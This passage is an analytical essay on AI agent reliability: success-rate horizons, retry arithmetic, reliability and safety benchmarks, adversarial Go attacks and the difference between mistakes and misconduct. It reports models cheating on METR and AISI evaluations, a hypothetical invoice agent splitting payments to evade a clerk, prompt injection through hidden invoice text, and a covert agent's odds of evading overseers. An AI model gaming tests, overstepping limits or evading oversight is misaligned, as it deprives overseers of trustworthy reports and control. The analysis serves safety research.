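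OpenAI's two success rates offer a rough check on the models, because the tasks in the second group are about twice as long. If the failure rate were constant, doubling the task length would square the success rate, so 46% would fall to 21% rather than the observed 35%. The actual drop corresponds to a k of about 0.44, closer to the human value than to the usual one for AI agents. Extending that curve gives a horizon of about 10 minutes at 80% success, in line with Naam's figures, but half a second at 99%, which is not a credible estimate. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the long tasks may differ from the short ones in more than length.

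The trend in 50% horizons is decent evidence of how fast reliability is improving, though it can't show how reliable an agent is now. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on 50% success reveals nothing about reliability, and he is right that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. But the ratio between two horizons in the Weibull formula depends only on the shape parameter k, and Hamilton found no link between k and model size. If k stays the same, the 99% horizon doubles whenever the 50% horizon does. METR's original data fit this, with doubling times of 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%.

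A fixed success rate can also make AI systems look further from human-level performance than they are. People fail more often on longer tasks too, so most professionals would miss a standard of 99% success on month-long projects. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues on similar grounds that METR's trends at fixed success rates probably understate progress towards human-level performance.

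### Operators, criminals and covert agents

How much an extra nine is worth depends on whether the user can try again. Suppose a company needs an agent to complete ten tasks without a failure, while a criminal needs it to succeed at one break-in and can try ten times. The company's chance of success is pass^10, and the criminal's is pass@10.

| Success rate per attempt | Company: all ten succeed | Criminal: at least one succeeds |
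|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 99% | almost 100% |

Once the agent succeeds half the time, the criminal has almost nothing to gain from further improvement, but the company still can't use the agent. Research that raises its success rate from 90% to 99.9% helps the company a great deal and barely helps the criminal. This conclusion is derived from the formulas rather than measured, and it assumes that attempts are independent and that failed attempts have no downside for the criminal.

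Attempts at a task are often not independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate on the mixed tasks is 50%, ten attempts at a randomly chosen task have a 67% chance of including at least one success and a 33% chance of all succeeding. If the attempts were independent, with the same 50% average success rate, those chances would be 99.9% and 0.1%. Retrying therefore helps the criminal less than the table suggests, and repetition hurts the company less. However, METR runs each task only six times, so a criminal who made a hundred attempts might succeed on some of the tasks that GPT-5 failed every time.

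A failed attempt can also rule out another try. A thief whose first mistake locks the account and alerts the bank needs reliability as much as the company does.

An AI agent that secretly pursues its own goal might get only one attempt, because its overseers would probably shut it down after a failure. Suppose its plan takes 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of going unnoticed. The whole plan has a 36% chance of going unnoticed, which rises to 98% if the chance per step rises to 99.9%. Those extra nines could matter a great deal to this agent, though they do little for a criminal with unlimited attempts. Unreliability therefore offers some protection against such an agent, and research that makes agents more reliable at everything they attempt would weaken that protection.

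### Fewer failures per use, more failures in total

A lower failure rate doesn't guarantee fewer failures. Suppose an agent's rate of serious failure falls from one in 1,000 uses to one in 100,000, while its use grows from 10,000 tasks a year to 100 million. Expected failures rise from 10 a year to 1,000, even though the agent is 100 times less likely to fail on each task.

Total expected harm is the number of uses, times the failure rate, times the average harm per failure. It falls over time only if

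nines gained > log₁₀(growth in use) + log₁₀(growth in harm per failure)

where growth means the new figure divided by the old one. In the example, the agent gained two nines and its use grew by a factor of 10^4. If the harm per failure stayed the same, the agent would have needed four nines just to keep the total at 10.

Whether the improvement caused more failures depends on how much the agent would have been used without it. If use would have reached 100 million anyway, the old failure rate would have caused 100,000 failures, and the improvement prevented 99,000 of them. If use would have stayed at 10,000, the improvement led to 990 extra failures, which people would have to weigh against the value of the additional work. The break-even point is a million uses, where the old agent would also have caused 1,000 failures. If the harm per failure stays the same, an improvement reduces total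 harm as long as it increases use by a smaller factor than it reduces the failure rate.

Economists have long argued about how strongly people respond to safer technology. In 1975 Sam Peltzman claimed that American drivers had offset the benefits of compulsory car safety equipment by driving more dangerously. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later found that seat-belt laws saved lives, with no significant sign of riskier driving. Aviation is also encouraging. Airlines carried more than ten times as many passengers in 2019 as in 1970, yet far fewer people died in crashes. Regulators contributed a lot to that improvement, and AI agents do not yet have equivalent regulators.

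Use of AI agents can grow much faster than air travel did. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62% between September and October 2026. The failure rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks fell by only 30% between March and October, from 77% to 54%. If spending tracks the number of attempts, one month's growth in use added more failures on those tasks than seven months of improvement removed. But spending also rises when researchers choose longer tasks or more expensive models. Most of the failures presumably did little damage.

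People may also check a reliable agent less carefully. In experiments on cockpit automation in the 1990s, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitoring a consistently reliable system missed more of its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. Suppose an invoice agent makes a serious error once in 1,000 payments and a clerk catches 95% of those errors, so one payment in 20,000 goes wrong. If the developer adds a nine and the company dismisses the clerk because errors are now so rare, one payment in 10,000 goes wrong, twice as many as before. The agent would have to gain more than 1.3 nines to replace the clerk without increasing the number of serious errors.

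## Whether rare failures decline as typical performance rises

Some gains in reliability, such as from 99.9% to 99.99%, could be a side effect of making models better at ordinary tasks. If rare failures decline in step with common ones, separate research on rare failures adds little, because capability research already reduces them. If they don't, reducing rare failures and improving average performance are distinct goals.

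Suppose an invoice agent gets 10% of its payments wrong and one error in 1,000 is a disaster, so disasters happen on one payment in 10,000. A better model cuts the error rate to 1%. If the mix of errors stays the same, disasters fall to one payment in 100,000 without anyone having worked on them. If the new model avoids only ordinary mistakes, disasters still happen on one payment in 10,000, and one error in 100 is now a disaster. Accuracy is 99% in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring how severe the remaining errors are or counting the disasters.

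### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) makes the broadest comparison so far. It tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from *τ-bench*. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but the study left out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

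Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. They asked each agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Another language model then searched the records for rule violations, such as changing a booking without checking the customer's identity.

From these data the researchers calculated twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Outcome consistency, for example, depends on the share p of attempts at a task that succeed:

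consistency = (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one attempt differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the attempts split three to two. An agent's score is the average over all tasks.

Some widely read figures from the project predate this formula. The earlier version overstated the spread between runs by a quarter, which reduced the score of every task with mixed results to zero. *New Paper*, a blog post about the draft by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, used that version to report outcome consistency scores of 30% to 75%. Those scores therefore amount to the share of tasks on which all five attempts agreed. With the corrected formula, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists scores between 0.55 and 0.87 for the 15 agents.

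Progress was uneven. Calibration improved noticeably, so answers that a recent model gives with 80% confidence are right closer to 80% of the time. Recent models also broke far fewer rules, though incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Outcome consistency improved little, as did discrimination, which is an agent's ability to assign higher confidence to tasks it completes than to tasks it fails. Discrimination generally rose on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Most agents handled tool failures well, but rewording an instruction could still lower their performance. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task.

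Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability lags behind capability. Their overall reliability score rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose on both.

The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and accuracy, calculated from Princeton's scores for the 15 agents. A correlation of 1 means that the measure ranks the agents in the same order as accuracy does, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated.

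| Measure | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall reliability | 0.9 |
| Calibration | 0.8 |
| Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.8 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.6 |
| Discrimination | 0.4 |
| Mildness of the violations that occur | 0.4 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.2 |

More accurate agents are more reliable by the study's overall score, but reliability improves more slowly than accuracy. The least accurate agent completes 17% of its tasks and scores 0.69 for reliability, and the most accurate completes 80% and scores 0.85. From one to the other, the failure rate falls by about a factor of four, but the gap to a perfect reliability score falls only by about a factor of two. Some measures barely improve, and even the most accurate agent scores only 0.54 on discrimination, where guessing would give 0.5.

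### Measures that ignore the failure rate

Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them. For instance, robustness to rewording is accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals. An agent that scores 50% on the originals and 45% on the reworded tasks gets 0.9. An agent that scores 90% and 81% also gets 0.9, even though it fails on 19% of the reworded tasks instead of 55%. Rabanser and colleagues explain in the blog post that accuracy is broadly about the rate of failures, while reliability is about their nature.

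Adjusting scores for accuracy is a sensible way to study how agents fail, but it limits what the finding shows about rare failures. Anyone an agent might harm cares about how often failures happen, and an adjusted score can stay flat while every kind of failure, including the rare and terrible ones, becomes much less common.

The adjustment is also incomplete. An agent that fails every time is perfectly consistent, so the least accurate agent scores 0.80 on outcome consistency, close to the best ones. The lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent that completes half of its tasks. A model that improves from very low to moderate accuracy can therefore become less consistent simply because it now succeeds sometimes.

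More importantly, the overall score leaves out safety. Rabanser and colleagues exclude it because safety violations are a tail phenomenon, and averaging them with other results would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. So the claim that reliability lags behind capability doesn't cover the two measures most relevant to rare failures, the frequency and severity of violations, and the more accurate agents did better on both. The five least accurate agents broke a rule on about 15% of tasks on average, and the five most accurate on about 3%. That is nearly a fivefold drop, compared with a threefold drop in ordinary failures. The average violation was also slightly milder among the more accurate agents. This looks like the optimistic version of the invoice example, in which better models make fewer errors of every kind.

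METR's early data had pointed the same way, since time horizons at 80% success grew as fast as horizons at 50%. But failing one time in five isn't rare, and the Princeton violations aren't catastrophes. The severity scale runs from 0.25 for a mild violation to 1 for a severe one, so the worst violation counts as only four times as bad as the mildest. The improvement also may not have followed automatically from higher capability. Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for calibration and safety, but can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods secret.

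They also argue that a highly capable model's reliability can be taken for granted only if its accuracy is perfect. A model that always succeeds is consistent, and it can be well calibrated just by claiming to be certain every time. But current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder ones. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can be very different to work with. If an agent always fails on the same kinds of invoice, a company can send those to a clerk, but if it fails on different invoices every day, the clerk has to check them all.

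This reply shows that accuracy and reliability are different quantities, but they can still change together, as they evidently do for the overall score.

Rabanser and colleagues are more cautious in the blog post, which lists ways they could be wrong. One is that accuracy might become so high that the nature of the remaining failures stops mattering. They think high-stakes autonomous work would need three to five nines for that, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there. The most accurate agent in the study has 0.7 of a nine. Another is that reliability is improving fast enough in absolute terms. They reject a linear projection of the recent trend, which would reach perfect reliability in three years, because, like Karpathy, they expect each nine to be about as hard to achieve as the last.

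### Safety benchmarks that track capability

An older study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), examined this question for safety tests in general. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores that varies most across the models. This combination accounted for 71% of the variation in scores, and a model's value on it is its capabilities score.

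Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, with higher safety scores always meaning safer behavior, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. For benchmarks that use pictures, they ranked image models by accuracy on ordinary photographs instead of capabilities score. They call any correlation below 0.4 low. Ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at about 0.68 on average.

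| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Recognize unusually difficult photographs | 0.98 |
| ANLI | Reason about sentences chosen because they fooled earlier models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| AdvGLUE | Do language tasks despite typos, rewording and distracting sentences | 0.66 |
| GCG | Refuse harmful requests followed by a computer-optimized string of text | −0.28 |
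| Human jailbreaks | Refuse harmful requests wrapped in tricks that people wrote | −0.31 |
| PGD | Recognize pictures after an attacker has adjusted the pixels | −0.42 |
| Sycophancy | Avoid repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks rose with capability. A company that has only trained a larger model can report its higher scores on those benchmarks as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They add that better scores don't necessarily mean less risk, because more capable models also know more about making weapons.

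By this standard, Princeton's overall reliability score behaves much like another capability test. One reason is that it measures predictability with the Brier score, the average squared gap between an agent's stated confidence and the result. A model that claims 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an average gap of 0.09. One that claims 60% and is right 60% of the time has a gap of 0.24, although it is just as honest about its uncertainty. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.96 across language models, against 0.20 for a measure of calibration alone. (Calibration does follow accuracy among the Princeton agents, perhaps because an agent that always claims to be sure is badly calibrated only if it often fails.)

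Ren and colleagues argue against the worst-case criterion. They list the distinction between corner cases and average cases among the "dubious" arguments for research on adversarial robustness, because it applies equally well to ImageNet-A and PGD, whose correlations with capability were at opposite ends of the scale. Every robustness test in the table uses hard or hostile inputs. If that were enough to separate safety from capability, all of them should have had low correlations.

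They are right that nobody could have predicted these numbers from the verbal argument alone, but the numbers do suggest a narrower version of that argument, limited to certain kinds of attack. Ordinary progress helped with difficult inputs, and even with inputs designed to fool earlier models, as in ANLI and AdvGLUE, but not with jailbreaks, including GCG's strings of text, or with PGD's adjusted pixels. The negative figure for PGD comes from 63 adversarially trained image models and is consistent with Gao's claim that worst-case and average performance compete for resources.

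Some of the evidence for this version is weak. With 26 models, a correlation of −0.31 is hard to distinguish from zero. The models are also old, and later researchers have found less stable patterns. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reexamined benchmarks for agents and found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and misalignment scores in a group of 21 models. When the group was enlarged to 40 models, the correlation shrank to −0.16, though the margin of error still included −0.45. Among models from the same company, the correlation was positive for some companies and negative for others, and averaged close to zero. Models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on who had made them, which suggests that a developer's choices matter at least as much as capability does.

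*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank models. Capability tests of the same concept mostly rank models similarly, but safety tests of the same concept do not. Safety tests can disagree without being bad, since a concept like harmlessness may have several unrelated parts. But the disagreement means that the answer to whether safety rises with capability depends on which test is used.

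### Superhuman Go programs

Programs that play the board game Go are the clearest case of excellent average performance with a serious weakness. In Go, two players place stones on a grid and capture each other's groups by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, because they expected it to be a hard target. It plays far better than any human. It also learned by playing against itself, so it faced an opponent in every training game, and good average results against opponents should predict good results against a hostile one.

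The researchers trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. Amateurs could easily beat this adversary, because it didn't play Go well. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, and KataGo didn't respond to the threat until it was too late. Human experts learned the trick and used it without a computer's help. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, the adversary won 72% of the time.

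Strong players rarely create such rings, so the weakness had hardly affected KataGo's results. But KataGo failed this way in nearly every game against an opponent who knew about the weakness.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three ways of repairing the weakness. KataGo's developer had already started some of the program's practice games from positions that contained the ring attack. The resulting version defended well against the original adversary, but a retrained adversary that built larger rings won 56% of games against it, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary used an unrelated attack that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against an earlier version of the repaired program that examined fewer positions per move.

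Tseng and colleagues next trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final program lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computing power, beat it in 81% of games. Finally, to test whether KataGo's design caused the weakness, the researchers trained a strong Go program with a different kind of neural network. That program lost 78% of its games to a ring attack.

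The repairs helped somewhat. The adversary that had won 81% of its games won only 4% when the defender examined eight times as many positions, and its training stalled at that point. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. They think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but that finding those attacks takes the most computing power, since the attacking side in their arms race used 18 times as much as the defending side.

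The Go results refute the claim that good enough average performance always makes a system robust. They are much less informative about systems that nobody is attacking. The attackers could also query an unchanging program as often as they liked, whereas a company that notices an attack can update its system or block the attacker.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger language models are more robust on some tasks but not on others. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) attacked models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns). To separate robustness from competence, they counted an attack as successful only if the model had handled the input correctly before the attack. When the task was judging film reviews, an attack succeeded nearly every time against the smallest model and less than 20%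 of the time against a 12-billion-parameter model. On spam detection, however, one model was easier to fool than another less than one-fiftieth its size, and when the task was comparing the lengths of words, size made no difference.

Size helped more reliably once the researchers trained models to resist attacks. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn from, and they often coped better with kinds of attack they hadn't seen. Attackers still had the advantage at every size tested, because attacks succeeded more often if both sides doubled their computing power. But the advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think it could eventually pass to the defenders if that trend continues.

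Other results depend on the kind of disturbance. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tested 21 models with up to 7 billion parameters and reports that larger models tolerate more mislabeled examples in their instructions, if they can do the task at all. Models trained to follow instructions tolerated about as many as models of the same size without that training. *FLUKE* (2025) examines small edits to mathematics problems, with no attacker involved. On its scale, where lower is better, Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 10 points for spelling errors with 8 billion parameters and 2 with 405 billion. For edits involving negation, it scored 22 at the smaller size and 18 at the larger. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) examines reward models, which grade the answers of other models during training. Of three sizes, the middle one was generally the most robust, and attacks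 that inserted extra sentences succeeded more often as size increased.

The best evidence for automatic improvement comes from giving models more time to reason. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested two of the company's models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In one experiment, a model had to solve an arithmetic problem despite planted text meant to make it answer 42. In another, it looked up facts on a website that contained hostile instructions. As the models reasoned for longer, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, although the researchers had not trained the models against these attacks. Longer reasoning also makes models better at ordinary problems, so the same change improved both average and adversarial performance.

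Longer reasoning helped against attacks only where the rules were clear. When attackers asked for harmful information, they often found wordings that didn't plainly break any rule, and extra reasoning didn't stop them. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a model also needs rules that cover the situation, knowledge of those rules, and the ability to tell its instructions apart from other text. Longer reasoning helps the model apply the rules but doesn't provide any of these.

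*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) confirmed that more inference-time compute makes smaller open models more robust, but found that longer reasoning makes a model less robust if an attacker can read the chain of reasoning. One likely reason is that every step is another chance to reveal forbidden information.

Results from attacks on working agents are less encouraging. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on a large public competition to break AI agents, found little or no consistent link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Turning on reasoning helped Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly, and longer reasoning made a negligible difference to OpenAI's o3-mini. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers an explanation for such differences. Extra reasoning helps most when an attack resembles something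 from the model's training, so it benefits already robust models more than others.

This matches what Howe and colleagues found about model size. More computing power makes adversarial training more effective, but it is a poor substitute for that training. A laboratory that only scaled up its models would get some robustness, though how much is hard to predict. It would get more from the same scaling if it also worked on attacks. Separate research on rare failures therefore adds a good deal when an adversary is looking for those failures, and it probably adds more as models grow.

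### Failures too rare for a benchmark

None of these studies observes a failure that happens once in a million tasks. By the 3/n rule, an agent that broke no serious rule on all 26 airline tasks could still break one on up to about 11% of such tasks. A clean record on the 165 GAIA tasks would lower that bound to about 1.8%. Repeating each task five times adds little, because the problems are the same. Both bounds are far too high to establish the 99.9% reliability that Rabanser and colleagues consider the minimum for high-stakes autonomous work.

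The attack studies can uncover failures that ordinary use would almost never produce, but they measure how hard it is to cause a failure on purpose. A developer can't work out how often a Go system would lose in ordinary play from its 97% loss rate against a program built to beat it. Most of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues compared are also averages and, like other averages, they don't account for how much harm each failure does.

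To learn whether very rare failures decline as typical performance rises, researchers would have to estimate the probability of those failures for several generations of models on the same tasks, using methods such as importance sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* shows that this is feasible for school mathematics, where a program can check every answer. For an agent that handles payments or medical records, researchers would first have to build a judge that errs less often than the agent fails.

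## Rare mistakes and rare misconduct

Even an accurate count of rare failures doesn't show what caused them. Suppose a company loses $50,000 through its invoice agent. The agent may have misread one digit of a supplier's account number. A fraudster may have given the agent new bank details in a sentence hidden in an invoice. Or the agent, with a backlog to clear by Friday, may have split a bogus $50,000 bill into six smaller payments, even though a manager had told it to leave every payment above $10,000 to a clerk.

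All three cases cause the same loss and have the same effect on any count of nines, but they are different kinds of failure. Misreading the digit is a mistake, in which a system tries to do the right thing and fails. The hidden sentence causes an induced failure, meaning one that somebody provokes. Splitting the bill is misconduct, in which a system competently does something it had no authority to do.

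The objection that reliability is part of capability applies well to mistakes but poorly to misconduct, as the example of the surgeon who steals kidneys showed. The agent that split the bill made six payments without error, and more skill might only have helped it find a less obvious way to get around the clerk.

Some induced failures resemble mistakes. An agent that can't tell its employer's instructions from text in a document lacks a useful skill, and a developer who teaches it that skill makes it more capable. But a chatbot that a criminal has persuaded to plan a fraud may plan it very well, and a developer who gets it to refuse limits its behavior without making it more capable.

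Induced failures also have no natural rate, because the rate depends on how hard somebody tries. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore measures the attacker's effort. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of work will put off a casual user, but a determined attacker can spend that long and then reuse or share the method.

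### Reliable parts in unsafe systems

Engineers argued about reliability and safety long before anyone applied the words to language models. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that they are different properties. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. She concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.

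One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed during its landing. Its landing legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers knew such legs would. The software's designers had understood these signals to mean touchdown, so the software switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software both met their specifications. The designers had not considered how the two would interact, so making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

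Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that produces its chemicals on schedule for years while releasing toxic material into the surrounding area. Someone who thinks reliability covers safety could call the lander as a whole unreliable, since its job was to land, but the plant does its job reliably and is still unsafe. Leveson also points out that reliability and safety can conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it may do more damage when it does, because it bursts at a higher pressure.

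Engineers usually deal with unreliable parts by adding spares, which has the same weakness. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain that redundancy protects against random failures but not against design errors. If a company uses a second copy of its invoice agent to check the first, it will catch many misread digits. But if both copies treat splitting a bill as acceptable, the second will approve the bills that the first splits.

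Some AI incidents in 2026 closely resemble the Mars Polar Lander failure. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. According to Anthropic, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A model that attacks a real system because it believes the system is a practice target has made a factual mistake, even though the harm comes from a competent attack. More skill at attacking would have made the result worse, while configuring the test correctly would have prevented it without any change to the model.

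Leveson's distinction is evidence against the idea that safety is just higher reliability, but it doesn't show that worst-case performance is what separates safety research from capability research. The chemical plant may leak every day, causing harm that is neither rare nor extreme on any one occasion, and stopping the leak is still safety work.

### Benign and malign failures

Christiano draws a related distinction in his 2018 review of worst-case techniques. In a malign failure, a system applies its intelligence to a goal that nobody intended. A benign failure has no such goal behind it, as when an unfamiliar input confuses the system. Benign failures can still do serious harm. For example, a program that freezes while controlling a dam's floodgates could flood a town.

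Greater skill should make benign failures rarer, but it makes an agent with an unintended goal more dangerous. The nines objection depends on the assumption that more capable systems fail less often, so it applies only to benign failures.

Misconduct is broader than malign failure. The agent that split the bill shared its manager's goal of an empty backlog and broke a rule to reach it. Another agent might break the same rule to pursue a goal of its own. Both count as misconduct, but a developer would probably have to fix them differently, by teaching the first agent to respect limits and changing the second agent's goal.

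An agent that really is cooperative plausibly needs no special training against disasters, since even modest ability is enough to recognize that nobody wants the company's savings wired away. But an agent that behaves well only in training may look the same, so some worst-case work is necessary to tell the two apart.

### Erratic errors and systematic errors

If rare failures were nearly all mistakes, misconduct would be a minor exception to the objection. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, provide the most direct evidence on this. They asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess", taking actions that serve no goal at all. To find out, they ran models many times on the same task and split the error into two parts:

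error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is the scatter of individual results around that average. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

where the sums run over all the tasks in a test. Suppose that one agent always fails on the same tenth of its invoices and gets the rest right. Its errors are entirely systematic, so its error-incoherence is 0. Another agent has a one-in-ten chance of failing on any invoice. On each invoice its squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01 and its variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 90%. Both agents succeed 90% of the time.

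The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models of different sizes. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and multiple-choice questions about safety. The researchers generally took at least 30 samples per question.

Errors became more erratic as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more erratic.

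As Qwen3 models grew, their errors on easy questions became more systematic, while their errors on the hardest questions became more erratic or stayed about the same. Hägele and colleagues describe the latter trend as noisy. They also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias (systematic error) fell faster than their variance (erratic error), so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

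If this pattern holds for long real-world tasks, the nines objection applies to many failures. An agent that goes off course after 500 steps has made a mistake, and one that stays on course for 5,000 is simply a better agent. Hägele and colleagues expect future systems' failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

On easy questions, by contrast, as large models become more consistent, their remaining errors are increasingly ones they make every time, so running the model again won't remove them. When the researchers averaged several o4-mini answers to each question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias didn't change. Redundancy has the same limit in Leveson's engineering examples. Averaging is also impractical for most real-world actions, such as bank transfers, which a company can't repeat eight times and average.

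Hägele and colleagues think their results make it relatively more important to study goals that developers specify badly. Their tasks had clear correct answers, so there was little room for a developer to reward the wrong thing. Where developers do reward the wrong thing, a more capable model will pursue it more accurately, and the resulting error may become the largest part of the total as other errors shrink. The study can't measure this error, because bias is defined only relative to a correct answer.

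Error-incoherence is variance's share of total error, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If bias² falls from 0.01 to 0.0005 and variance from 0.09 to 0.009, total error drops by about nine tenths, but error-incoherence rises from 90% to 95%. Another limitation is that the safety questions tested what models answered, which may differ from what they would do.

A more serious problem is that variance says nothing about purpose. Suppose an agent deliberately diverts a payment in a share p of its runs on some task. With a diverted payment scored as 1 and a proper one as 0, its squared bias is p², its variance is p(1 − p), and its error-incoherence is

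1 − p

An agent that commits a carefully planned fraud in one run out of 10,000 therefore scores 99.99%, the same as an agent that misreads a digit equally often. The rarer the misconduct, the more it resembles an accident on this measure. The study is good evidence that common failures on long tasks are often erratic, but it can't show that rare failures are unintentional.

### How cheating changes a time horizon

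Misconduct can also make capability hard to measure, as METR found when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It usually marks a cheating run as a failure, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

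| How METR counts runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Even at the fastest growth rate METR had estimated, the field would need more than a year to achieve an increase that large. The Decoder points out that GPT-5.6 Sol ranks either slightly below Claude Mythos Preview or far above it, depending on which estimate is used.

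METR considers none of the three figures robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and METR's tests aren't reliable anywhere near 270 hours. METR judged from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

How to count a cheating run depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A customer who wants honest work should count it as a failure, because the customer didn't get any. Someone who wants to know whether the model could have done the task honestly can reasonably leave the run out, since it gives little evidence when the model didn't try to. Counting it as a success measures what the model can get past a scorer, which might interest someone worried about an agent that deceives its overseers.

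This gives the nines objection some support, because nobody could quantify what GPT-5.6 Sol can do without first deciding which conduct was acceptable. But the model's skill is the same in all three rows of the table. The horizon changes only because people judge the same behavior differently, so the table doesn't show that honesty is another skill.

METR found the openness of the cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Unlike a drop in misread digits, which is plainly good news, a drop in observed misconduct could mean that a system has improved or that it has become better at hiding. The 3/n rule for clean test records assumes that testers see every failure, including any the system hides.

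### Misconduct that isn't rare

The worst-case criterion also has a problem, because misconduct is sometimes common. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers five models from OpenAI and Anthropic in cybersecurity tests with explicit rules. All five sometimes tried to cheat. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. These are lower bounds, because AISI's program for detecting cheating may have missed some.

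Some of these attempts may have been misunderstandings. AISI uses "cheating" without implying an intention to deceive, and the models often described their actions as permitted when AISI asked about them. In other runs, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway, which is hard to describe as a failed attempt to follow the rules.

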